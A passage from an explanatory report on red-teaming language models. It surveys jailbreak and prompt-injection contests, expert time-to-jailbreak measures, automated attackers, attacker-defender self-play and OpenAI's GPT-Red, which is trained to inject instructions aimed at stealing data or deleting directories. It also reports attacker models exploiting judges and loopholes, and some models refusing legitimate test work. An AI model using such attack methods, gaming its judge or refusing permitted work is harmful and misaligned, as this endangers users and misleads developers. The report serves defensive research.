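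The organisers now share their findings more cautiously than Anthropic did in 2022, when it published its dataset of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI and CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, received the full data. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that failed against every closed model.

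Gray Swan has repeated the contest on indirect prompt injection several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, lists six editions between late 2025 and August 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to add new scenarios each week until 2 November. This time participants faced models with their safeguards on, working inside the same software that runs them as commercial agents. These conditions are closer to what an outsider would face, but they make the success rates not directly comparable with those of 2025. Gray Swan also holds private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, with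 vetted testers who sign confidentiality agreements.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

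Zou and colleagues also found that attacks on the more robust models carried over best to other models, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over.

So harder targets went with stronger attacks, as the first claim predicts. But neither contest involved rounds of repair, so a defender that keeps learning can't explain the result. It fits better with Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion that a strong frozen target may be enough. Selection could also explain it, because a robust model blocks weak attacks and leaves only strong ones to be counted, even if nobody invents anything new. To tell these explanations apart, organisers would have to assign some participants to strong models and others to weak ones, then compare their attacks on a model neither group had seen.

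### Expert hours to a jailbreak

UK AISI instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak has to extract forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. For the second, they needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

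The second system took about 40 times as long to break, but this ratio is very uncertain. If each figure comes from a single search, with the same chance of success in every minute, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times runs from 1.1 to about 1,600. The difference in the work required is better evidence of progress. Anyone who followed the public discussion of jailbreaks could have broken the first system, while the second required original work.

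The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, says that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. Developers have built extra safeguards specifically against biological misuse, and AISI points out that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without refusing legitimate work.

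More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. AISI compared robustness in the spring 2025 contest with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found that the scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues found an about equally weak correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success. However, they had only 13 models, and the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of that size runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Davies credits the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. His comparison of biological and other requests supports this, because the time differed by a factor of 30 even though the model's capability was the same.

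Expert hours measure how long a skilled person takes to find the first working attack. They don't measure how long a novice would need, which UK AISI expects to be far longer, or whether a novice could use the model's answers. Automation also complicates the measure. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, finding an attack may depend mainly on computing power rather than an expert's time.

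Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The experts' skill changes between tests, so a team with two years of jailbreaking experience may break a much better system in the same time. In his experience, whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. This first-hand account gives some support to the first claim, though the team might have improved with practice anyway.

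Time limits matter for the same reason. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in the second system after seven hours. With a six-hour limit, they would have reported none, even though the system would have been just as vulnerable.

### The same prompts for every model

People can also write a set of attacks once and send it unchanged to every model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports one such test by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of capability that an attacker might want, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A model judged the replies and counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to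 act on.

The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model was below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

This is a static test of single messages, even though people wrote them. Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and they recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run code. A rate below 1% on single messages is therefore weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could get from the same model. In Zou and colleagues' follow-up tests, one attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models.

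Scale has an interest in finding large differences between models, because they give customers a reason to buy testing. It also wrote the prompts and set the scoring rules. The gap between 44% and 1% is probably too wide for these choices to explain, but an independent test would give more convincing evidence of the smaller differences.

Scale's method for human graders is more careful than the one Anthropic used in 2022. Graders score how harmful the request is before they read the reply, because the harmfulness of the reply would influence how they judge the request. Then they score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. For example, giving the user a working scanner for security holes is a medium-level failure if they asked to check their own code and a critical one if they named a target. Scale also counts over-refusal as a failure, which matters in cybersecurity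 because most people who ask for help are defenders.

### A few good testers

Fewer people do most of the work than the number of participants suggests. In 2022 about 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and in Dziemian and colleagues' contest the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person's idea can also change the result. The most widely successful template in that contest presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. It worked in 63 slight variations, all from the same participant, across 21 scenarios and nine models. If that person hadn't entered, the models might have looked considerably safer.

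Skilled testers may be getting harder to find. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. His company trains and recruits testers, so he has a commercial reason to stress the shortage. But he also thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

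Human testing costs more than the prize money. The $40,000 in prizes in Dziemian and colleagues' contest works out at about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per successful attempt, but this leaves out the organisers' work and the unpaid hours of everyone who won nothing. A three-week contest is also too slow for a developer who wants to attack a model after every round of training.

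## Automated attackers against frozen models

An automated attacker is fast enough to run after every round of training. In the simplest setup, the defender is frozen while the attacker searches for inputs that make it fail. These experiments show how much an attacker can improve when the defender does not learn.

### Four ways to search

Automated attackers belong to four families, although many systems combine them.

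The kind of automated attacker that needs the fewest resources is a prompted model, such as Guo and colleagues' attacker, which revises its attack after each attempt without changing its weights. Everything it learns about the defender is in the transcript. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes three well-known versions. PAIR keeps refining one attack, TAP grows a tree of candidate attacks and prunes the weak branches, and Crescendo moves a single conversation towards the forbidden subject in small steps.

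Other attackers treat the attack as a string of text to optimise. A program makes many small changes, scores each variant, keeps the best and repeats. The score might be the probability that the defender starts its reply by agreeing. With white-box access, the program can calculate which changes should raise the score. Without it, the program can mutate and recombine the better variants. The results often look like gibberish. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) consider such attacks useful for finding the limits of a model's robustness, but unlike anything a real user would write.

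Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's own weights. The developer has to train the attacker first, but it can then write an attack for a new goal without a long search.

Finally, an agent can choose from a library of published techniques, such as role play or translation into a rare language, and combine them. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%. The same model both wrote and judged the attacks, and Dreadnode hadn't formally compared the agent with human experts. The model directing the agent sometimes refused to organise legitimate tests because it classified the tester's goal as harmful.

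### Paying the attacker for novelty

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning becomes good at whatever its reward measures. A simple reward for one attack is

R = S × V + λN

S is the judge's score for success, from 0 to 1. V is 1 if the attack is valid (readable and still a request for the forbidden thing) and 0 otherwise. N measures how much the attack differs from the attacker's recent ones, and λ sets the weight given to that novelty.

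In an invented example, role play succeeds 60% of the time and translation 40%. The attacker can also write nonsense, which is never valid. N is the share of recent attacks that used a different tactic. Training shifts the attacker towards whichever tactic currently gets more reward.

Without the bonus, the reward is 0.6 for role play and 0.4 for translation, no matter how often the attacker has used them. If each round of training multiplies a tactic's share by its reward and then rescales the shares, an attacker that starts with an even split between the two will use role play 98% of the time after ten rounds, which is an example of mode collapse. A developer who saw only the success rate rise from 50% to almost 60% might take that for progress.

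With λ set to 0.5, a tactic's reward falls as the attacker uses it more. When role play makes up 70% of attacks and translation 30%, their rewards are equal (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 for role play and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75 for translation), so training stops changing the mix.

| Weight on novelty (λ) | Role play | Translation | Nonsense | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
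| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 54% |
| 4 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 38% |

In this example, a λ below 0.2 is too small to prevent collapse, and a λ above 1 makes nonsense worth writing, because the bonus rewards new attacks even when they fail. Beutel and colleagues avoid that problem by multiplying the success and novelty scores instead of adding them, so a new attack that fails earns almost nothing.

Novelty is also hard to measure. Researchers usually convert each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its novelty score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised length. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards that compare new attacks with old ones encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

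### From one trick to unseen goals

Mode collapse appeared in some of the earliest work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write questions, a DeepMind chatbot to answer them and a classifier to flag the offensive answers. Given only a short prompt asking for a list of questions, the first model wrote half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

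They then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. The reward penalised any output that wasn't a question. A second penalty, for drifting from the starting model, was meant to stop the questions from becoming repetitive. When this second penalty was weakest, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset.

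Almost three years later, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the problem into two steps. They used a model to generate a varied list of goals, each with its own test of success, and then trained an attacker to reach those goals against GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker made five attempts at each goal and received a higher reward when an attempt differed from its earlier ones. To reward new tactics rather than new subjects, the researchers removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal and compared the rest, which mostly reflected style.

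| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks. But these success rates came from a general moderation tool, which flags any kind of unsafe text. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the defender had done what the attacker was assigned to make it do, the success rate of their multi-step attackers fell to 3%. Those attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation tool and ignored their assigned goals. They did better at indirect prompt injection, where the reward depended only on the specific goal, and the full method succeeded 35% of the time.

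Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, wanted an attacker that could pursue goals it had never trained on. The NVIDIA team trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on 15 goals. Most involved abusive language, such as insults, threats and slurs, but a few did not, such as obtaining Windows 10 product keys. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a checklist of five yes-or-no questions for the judge. An attack earned 1 if it succeeded, 0 if it failed and −0.2 if it was badly formatted. Each training run attacked one frozen model, which was Qwen3-8B itself, Google's Gemma 3 12B or Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

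The team then tested the attacker against Qwen3-8B and Gemma on six unseen goals, all related to code. These included getting the target to produce malware, hidden control characters that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs that import software packages that don't exist. An outsider could register such a package name and fill the package with malicious code.

| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker |
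|---|---|---|
| 15 training goals | 33.9% | 85% |
| 6 unseen goals | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The figures in the last column come from the version that did best in validation on the training goals. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals. Some of the attacker's skill therefore carried over to new goals, but much less than one would expect from the 85%. The two rows also used different judges. The checklists that supplied the training reward also scored the first row, while simple programs that search the reply for telltale patterns scored the second. On some unseen goals both attackers scored zero because the model that wrote the examples had changed the goal, so the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the program checked for.

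Padmakumar and colleagues also added a novelty bonus, weighted equally with success. In one configuration, it made the attacks more varied and more successful on unseen goals. When they added it to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker succeeded very rarely, even on its training goals. They didn't have the computing power to try other weights.

### What fifteen rounds add to one

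Attackers that adapt without training can also do much better than a single attempt suggests. Jain and colleagues at the cloud company Lambda built a benchmark of 21 scenarios and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In one scenario, the defender reviews a conference paper whose scores are too low for acceptance, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it.

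Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, five times in every scenario, for a total of 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies, but the defender started fresh each round, as it would if an outsider kept opening new sessions. The table shows the share of battles in which the defender had failed by each round.

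| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

One round of testing would have revealed almost nothing wrong with any of these models. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, the limit Jain and colleagues had set because of cost.

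More attempts would raise the figures even if the attacker learned nothing. Fifteen independent attempts at the overall first-round rate of 0.3% would succeed in about 5% of battles, compared with the 11% observed. But that rate is based on only three successes, and a separate experiment gives better evidence. On three scenarios, with 15 attempts per battle, attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that couldn't won none of 36. The difference is too large to be chance, but it may not all come from studying the defender's replies, because an attacker with no memory also can't check whether it is repeating an earlier attempt.

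The results also depended on which model attacked. In the scenario where a code reviewer must reject a vulnerable program, Opus won 13 of 15 battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won none. In a scenario where a shopkeeper in a game must not give goods away, GPT-5.4 won 8 of 15 and Opus won none. A developer using only one of them would have missed a weakness that the other found.

Jain and colleagues also report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. This is weaker evidence for using several attackers, because they removed only exact duplicates and added the three attackers' totals to get the combined figure. The three together also had three times as many battles, and the best single attacker might have found even more with the same number.

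### Combining known requests and tactics

The bank Capital One tested an attacker that learns which published requests and tactics to combine. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers had collected. These form about 670 million pairs, far too many to try them all. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combined requests and tactics at random.

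Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a bandit, an algorithm named after the slot machines a gambler must choose between, either playing the one that has paid best or trying others that might pay more. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network predicts how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from its predicted range and selects the highest, so it sometimes selects a combination whose prediction is very uncertain. An attacker model turns the selected combination into an attack, the frozen defender replies, a judge scores the reply, and the network learns from the result. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so it has to apply what it learned to similar ones.

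They tested one setting that explored widely and another that concentrated on what had already worked. These are the results of 10,000 trials against Meta's Llama 3 70B:

| Method | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| Bandit, exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Bandit, concentrating | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

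The concentrating bandit succeeded five times as often as random combination, but it covered only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit covered the most requests, with about a third as many successes as the concentrating bandit. A developer collecting examples for training might therefore prefer the exploring bandit despite its lower success rate.

Some of what the bandit learned applied to another model. After training against the weaker Mistral 7B, the concentrating version succeeded 25% of the time against Llama 3 70B without further training. Random combination succeeded 9% of the time, and a bandit trained on Llama itself succeeded 45% of the time.

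Zymet and colleagues compared the attacker with other methods on HarmBench, a public set of 400 forbidden requests. The attacker had up to 150 attempts at each request, and one success was enough to count the request as broken. It broke all of them on Mistral 7B and 93.4% on Llama 3 70B. The best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, had scored 67.2% on Llama, but Zymet and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper and didn't rerun the method. With so many attempts, a high score doesn't require a reliable attack. If every request were equally difficult, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would be enough to break 93.4% of them.

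### When the judge is wrong

Allowing many attempts also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose that no attack works, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. After 150 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%, so a completely robust model would appear to fail on most requests. Even an error rate of 0.1% would produce a reported success rate of 14%. These figures assume that the errors are random, but an attacker that learns from the judge will search for replies that the judge tends to misclassify.

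In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker only to obtain malware. Software can't reliably distinguish malware from a legitimate tool, so the program judging the replies just checked whether they contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, and the defender often replied with some code, which counted as a success. The researchers saw little of this once they trained the attacker on many goals with a separate checklist for each.

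Rules can also be ambiguous. In Jain and colleagues' code-review scenario, the scoring program checked whether the reviewer had approved the code but not which code it had approved, so an attacker could win by submitting a repaired version. In another scenario, a support assistant was not allowed to put a certain referral code in any reply. The attacker won even if the referral code appeared only in a reply to the attacker's own message, where it would do little damage. That scenario accounted for 30 of the 108 successes in the main experiment.

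Jain and colleagues saved every conversation, so they could score them again under other rules. Leaving out approvals that might involve repaired code reduced the number of successful attacks from 108 to 97. Counting any appearance of a protected marker, even inside a refusal, raised it to 152. The overall success rate was between 10% and 16%, depending on the definition. Their conference abstract gave the range across the three defenders as 8.3% to 19.0%, but the later paper gives 7.9% to 16.8%.

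The rules made an even larger difference in their competition on an OpenAI open-weight model. Attackers won 23% of the battles under the original scoring, but in 838 of those wins the defender's software had crashed or timed out. Without the crashes, and under stricter rules, attackers won 13%.

Judges can also miss real failures. One of the benchmark's programs ignored leaks that appeared near the wording of a refusal, and it treated part of a protected email address as such wording. NVIDIA's malware detector missed code in languages it didn't recognise. Perez and colleagues consider missed failures worse than false alarms, because people can review what a classifier flags but won't look at what it misses.

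Researchers can reduce these errors by testing with a different judge from the one used in training, as Zymet and colleagues did on HarmBench. This catches an attacker that has learned to exploit flaws specific to one judge, but not mistakes that both judges make. An expert in the relevant field still has to read a sample of the successes and failures.

### Speed, cost and the next version of the model

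Frozen defenders make automated testing fast and cheap. The 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B took Zymet and colleagues 10 to 12 hours on ten graphics processors. If an hour on one processor costs $2, the concentrating bandit's successes cost about 5 cents each. The prize money in Dziemian and colleagues' human contest came to almost $5 per success, but those participants attacked much stronger models. Jain and colleagues' attackers needed roughly an hour of running time and a million tokens for each success against frontier models.

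The coverage of automated attackers is less certain. They can work through thousands of listed requests and record which ones they tried, which human testers rarely do. But they can miss goals that nobody listed, and attacker models sometimes refuse to write the attacks.

These experiments also show that an attacker can improve a great deal without a learning opponent. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker went from 34% to 85% on its training goals against an unchanging target. Self-play of the kind that produced GPT-Red has to do better than this with the same computing power to support the first claim.

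An attack that succeeds against a frozen model may fail when repeated. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times on each of three models. The sequences worked 67% of the time on the model that had originally failed and 12% of the time on the other two. A developer who replays an attack once after a repair and sees it fail has therefore learned little, because a third of the replays on the original model failed without any repair.

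The replays also showed that attacks that beat a harder target do not always carry over to other models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate, but the attacks that had beaten it worked in only 8 of 72 replays on the other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked in 26 of 36 replays on Gemini. Many of the successes against Opus came from the scenario with the stored password, where it was unusually weak, so those attacks may have exploited something specific to that model.

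To test how attacks fare after a repair, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Opus then started over, with 15 new rounds to find a way past the change. Across six scenarios, its wins fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. Wins using forged reviewer scores fell from 13 of 45 to none, but the stored password leaked in 18 of 45 battles both before and after the change. The added paragraph addressed false claims of authority, which the password attacks didn't depend on.

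That experiment covers one repair and one new attack, with an attacker whose weights didn't change. Zymet and colleagues suggest using their method to find weaknesses as they reappear during safety training, but tested it only on frozen models. Padmakumar and colleagues leave to future work whether their attacks would help train a better defender.

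## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

Experiments that train the attacker and defender together come closest to testing the claim that repeated rounds produce the strongest attacks. But most of the published comparisons test whether joint training produces a better defender, which is a different question because a defender can improve a great deal without ever facing the strongest possible attacks.

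### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues had a single language model alternate between attacking and defending. As the attacker, it rewrites a plain request to disguise harmful intent or to make a harmless request look suspicious, and as the defender it answers the rewritten request. In both roles the model reasons privately first, and its opponent sees only the finished text. A separate safety model, WildGuard, then determines whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

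The defender scores points for avoiding harm and for refusing only when it should, and the attacker gets the opposite score. If each part is worth one point, the game pays as follows:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
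| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also loses points if its rewriting turns a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

These scores still favour caution. If the defender thinks a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, refusing scores 2*p* on average and answering scores 2 − 4*p*, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is above one third. A developer who wants a less cautious model would have to change the points.

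Liu and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters this way and, for comparison, trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for the largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns of figures show the share of jailbreak prompts in two public test sets that drew a harmful reply. The last column shows the share of chat comparisons that the model won against GPT-4o.

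| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Chat comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary chat | 50.5% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary chat | 37.2% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

The defenders trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of those attacks but did worse on the test sets, which suggests that they had learned the particular attacks too well. Self-play alone takes 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, so the extra training might explain part of its advantage. But with ordinary chat examples mixed in, the two methods took almost the same time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and self-play still produced the safer defender. The chat examples restored the model's conversational quality but made it somewhat less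 safe.

Attacks that unfold over a whole conversation remained a serious problem. X-Teaming, in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 76% of the time before self-play and 66% afterwards. The success rate of PAIR, which refines a single message, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The defender improved most against single-message attacks, the kind it had trained against.

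Liu and colleagues measured how varied the attacks were. The self-play attacker used the equivalent of 4.6 equally common tactics, compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained against a frozen defender. The self-play attacks were also much harder for the original model to predict, which is some evidence that they were new. Neither result shows that the attacks were strong.

When the researchers removed the private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, even though the defender was still learning. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the defender trained against these attacks was about as robust, with 30.8% of WildJailbreak prompts succeeding compared with 27.2% for the full method. On the Llama model, the defender trained without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 93.6% for the full method. Variety in the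 attacks may therefore matter less for blocking harm than researchers often assume. The private reasoning may have helped mainly by letting the defender tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Leaving the attacker untrained

A fixed set of attacks is a weak baseline for evaluating self-play. A frozen attacker that writes new attacks should be a stronger one, and Paulus and colleagues included it in their comparison. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. The attacker rewrites each request in two ways, the defender answers each version twice, and a judge picks the better of each pair. The researchers used comparisons because judges are better at picking the safer of two replies than at scoring a single reply.

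They then changed one part of the method at a time. One version used a frozen attacker that had learned to write in the correct format but not to succeed. The figures show the share of prompts from three sets of jailbreaks that drew harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
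| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Examples from the latest models only | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker halved the failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The defender kept most of its improvement over the original model even when the attacker was not trained. The choice of judge and the use of a running average of recent models to generate examples both mattered more than training the attacker. The contest between attacker and defender therefore explains only part of the fall from 69.6% to 8.5%.

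The jointly trained attacker was good but not exceptional. Paulus and colleagues let it write ten attacks per HarmBench request without seeing any replies, and compared it with established search methods.

| Attack | Original Qwen | Qwen after AdvGame | Original Llama | Llama after AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
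| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 9.7% |

On the original Llama, it did worse than all three. GCG, a white-box search that appends optimised text to a request, was the most successful attack against both trained defenders, and broke more than twice as many requests as the attacker they had trained with. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately limited their defence to attacks written in natural language, so GCG lay outside their threat model. Still, a developer who tested these defenders only against the attacker they had trained with would have underestimated how often they could be broken.

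The trained Llama also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. It answered 69.9% of them, down from 98.8%, although it improved slightly on another test of over-refusal. Qwen's answer rate fell much less, from 100% to 94.4%.

### When the players cheat

Joint training depends on a judge, and both sides learn to exploit it. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore train the judge too. They update the attacker, then the defender, then the judge, and repeat. The attacker earns points for success against the current defender and against models from other families, and loses points for repeating itself. The defender earns −1 for a dangerous reply, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a reply that is safe and useful. The judge learns from labels that several other models assign to each reply by majority vote.

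After 16 rounds of 200 training steps, the largest attacker's success rate had risen from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 90% against NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Over ten rounds, the success rate of attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, against the largest defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. These comparisons between trained and untrained models show that the method works, but a long run against frozen targets might also have tripled the attacker's success rate.

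Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also alternated between training the attacker and training the defender, and used fixed rules to catch cheating that their judge might miss. An attacker that answers the forbidden question itself, instead of persuading the defender to answer it, gets no points for its prompt. The defender gets nothing if it replies to an English request mostly in another script, a trick that could confuse the judge. The researchers also found that models stripped of their safety training were willing to write attacks but weren't automatically good at finding a particular defender's weaknesses.

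Bullwinkel and colleagues link their attacker's mode collapse to GRPO, the algorithm they used to train it. But Tan and colleagues also used a GRPO-based method, with several targets and a penalty for repetition, and report that their attacker's output stayed varied.

### What GPT-Red may do

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, having trained it on a far larger scale than any of these academic systems. The training started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and mainly taught it to write prompt injections.

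GPT-Red can alter one tool result, or a small set of files that the user has no special reason to trust, such as downloaded market reports. It can't alter privileged files, such as those that hold the user's standing instructions. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original version of the text it will change. It has a limited number of attempts against the defender. After an attempt, it sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories.

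GPT-Red is in some ways better informed than a real attacker. The thief in the email example could open his own account and watch what the assistant does, but he would rarely see its word probabilities. He could, however, plant instructions in an email, a calendar entry and a shared file at once, which GPT-Red cannot do.

One iteration of training has seven steps. Applied to the email assistant, they would run like this:

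1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders. Here the user wants a summary of new mail.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal, such as the body of one email and the theft of a private file. It also tells GPT-Red what the user asked for.
3. GPT-Red drafts an email, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. When it is satisfied, or out of time, it submits a final version. The program discards the practice runs.
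4. The program checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. It puts the final email into the inbox and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. It scores the attacker on whether the file left the company, and the defender on whether it completed the summary properly.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two scores in step 6 needn't be opposites. If the assistant keeps the file safe but produces a useless summary, neither side wins. The defender therefore can't do well by refusing to read email, and GPT-Red gains nothing by merely confusing the defender. Paulus and colleagues objected to zero-sum games because they reward the attacker for causing such confusion. For direct prompt injections, OpenAI often does make the scores opposites, and a program can usually check whether the model obeyed its higher-ranking instructions.

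Step 4 keeps the attacker within the threat model. Programs and other models reject attacks that, for example, are too long or don't match the format of the tool result they replace. For jailbreaks, a judge measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI also rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden information and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

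GPT-Red still found loopholes. In one direct injection task, the system message forbade symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for the answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted this as a violation. OpenAI says its attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. Training on these false successes may teach a model something the developer didn't intend.

### Turning ordinary work into attack scenarios

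OpenAI gets enough settings for this training by reusing the tasks that teach its models to be useful. In these tasks, a model might research a question on the web, look something up in a calendar or fix a program. When the model calls a tool, the training program lets GPT-Red edit the result before the model receives it.

The same method works with images. GPT-Red can use an image generator to change an advertisement on a web page or replace a scanned document. A replacement must keep the facts the user needs, so the defender can still complete the original task. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a false web address.

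When OpenAI adds a new kind of work to its models' training, it can also add attacks on that work, so it doesn't have to guess which products attackers will care about. But the attacks can only be as varied as the tasks, and a person might think to hide instructions in a place that no training task includes.

### Do repeated rounds make the attacker stronger?

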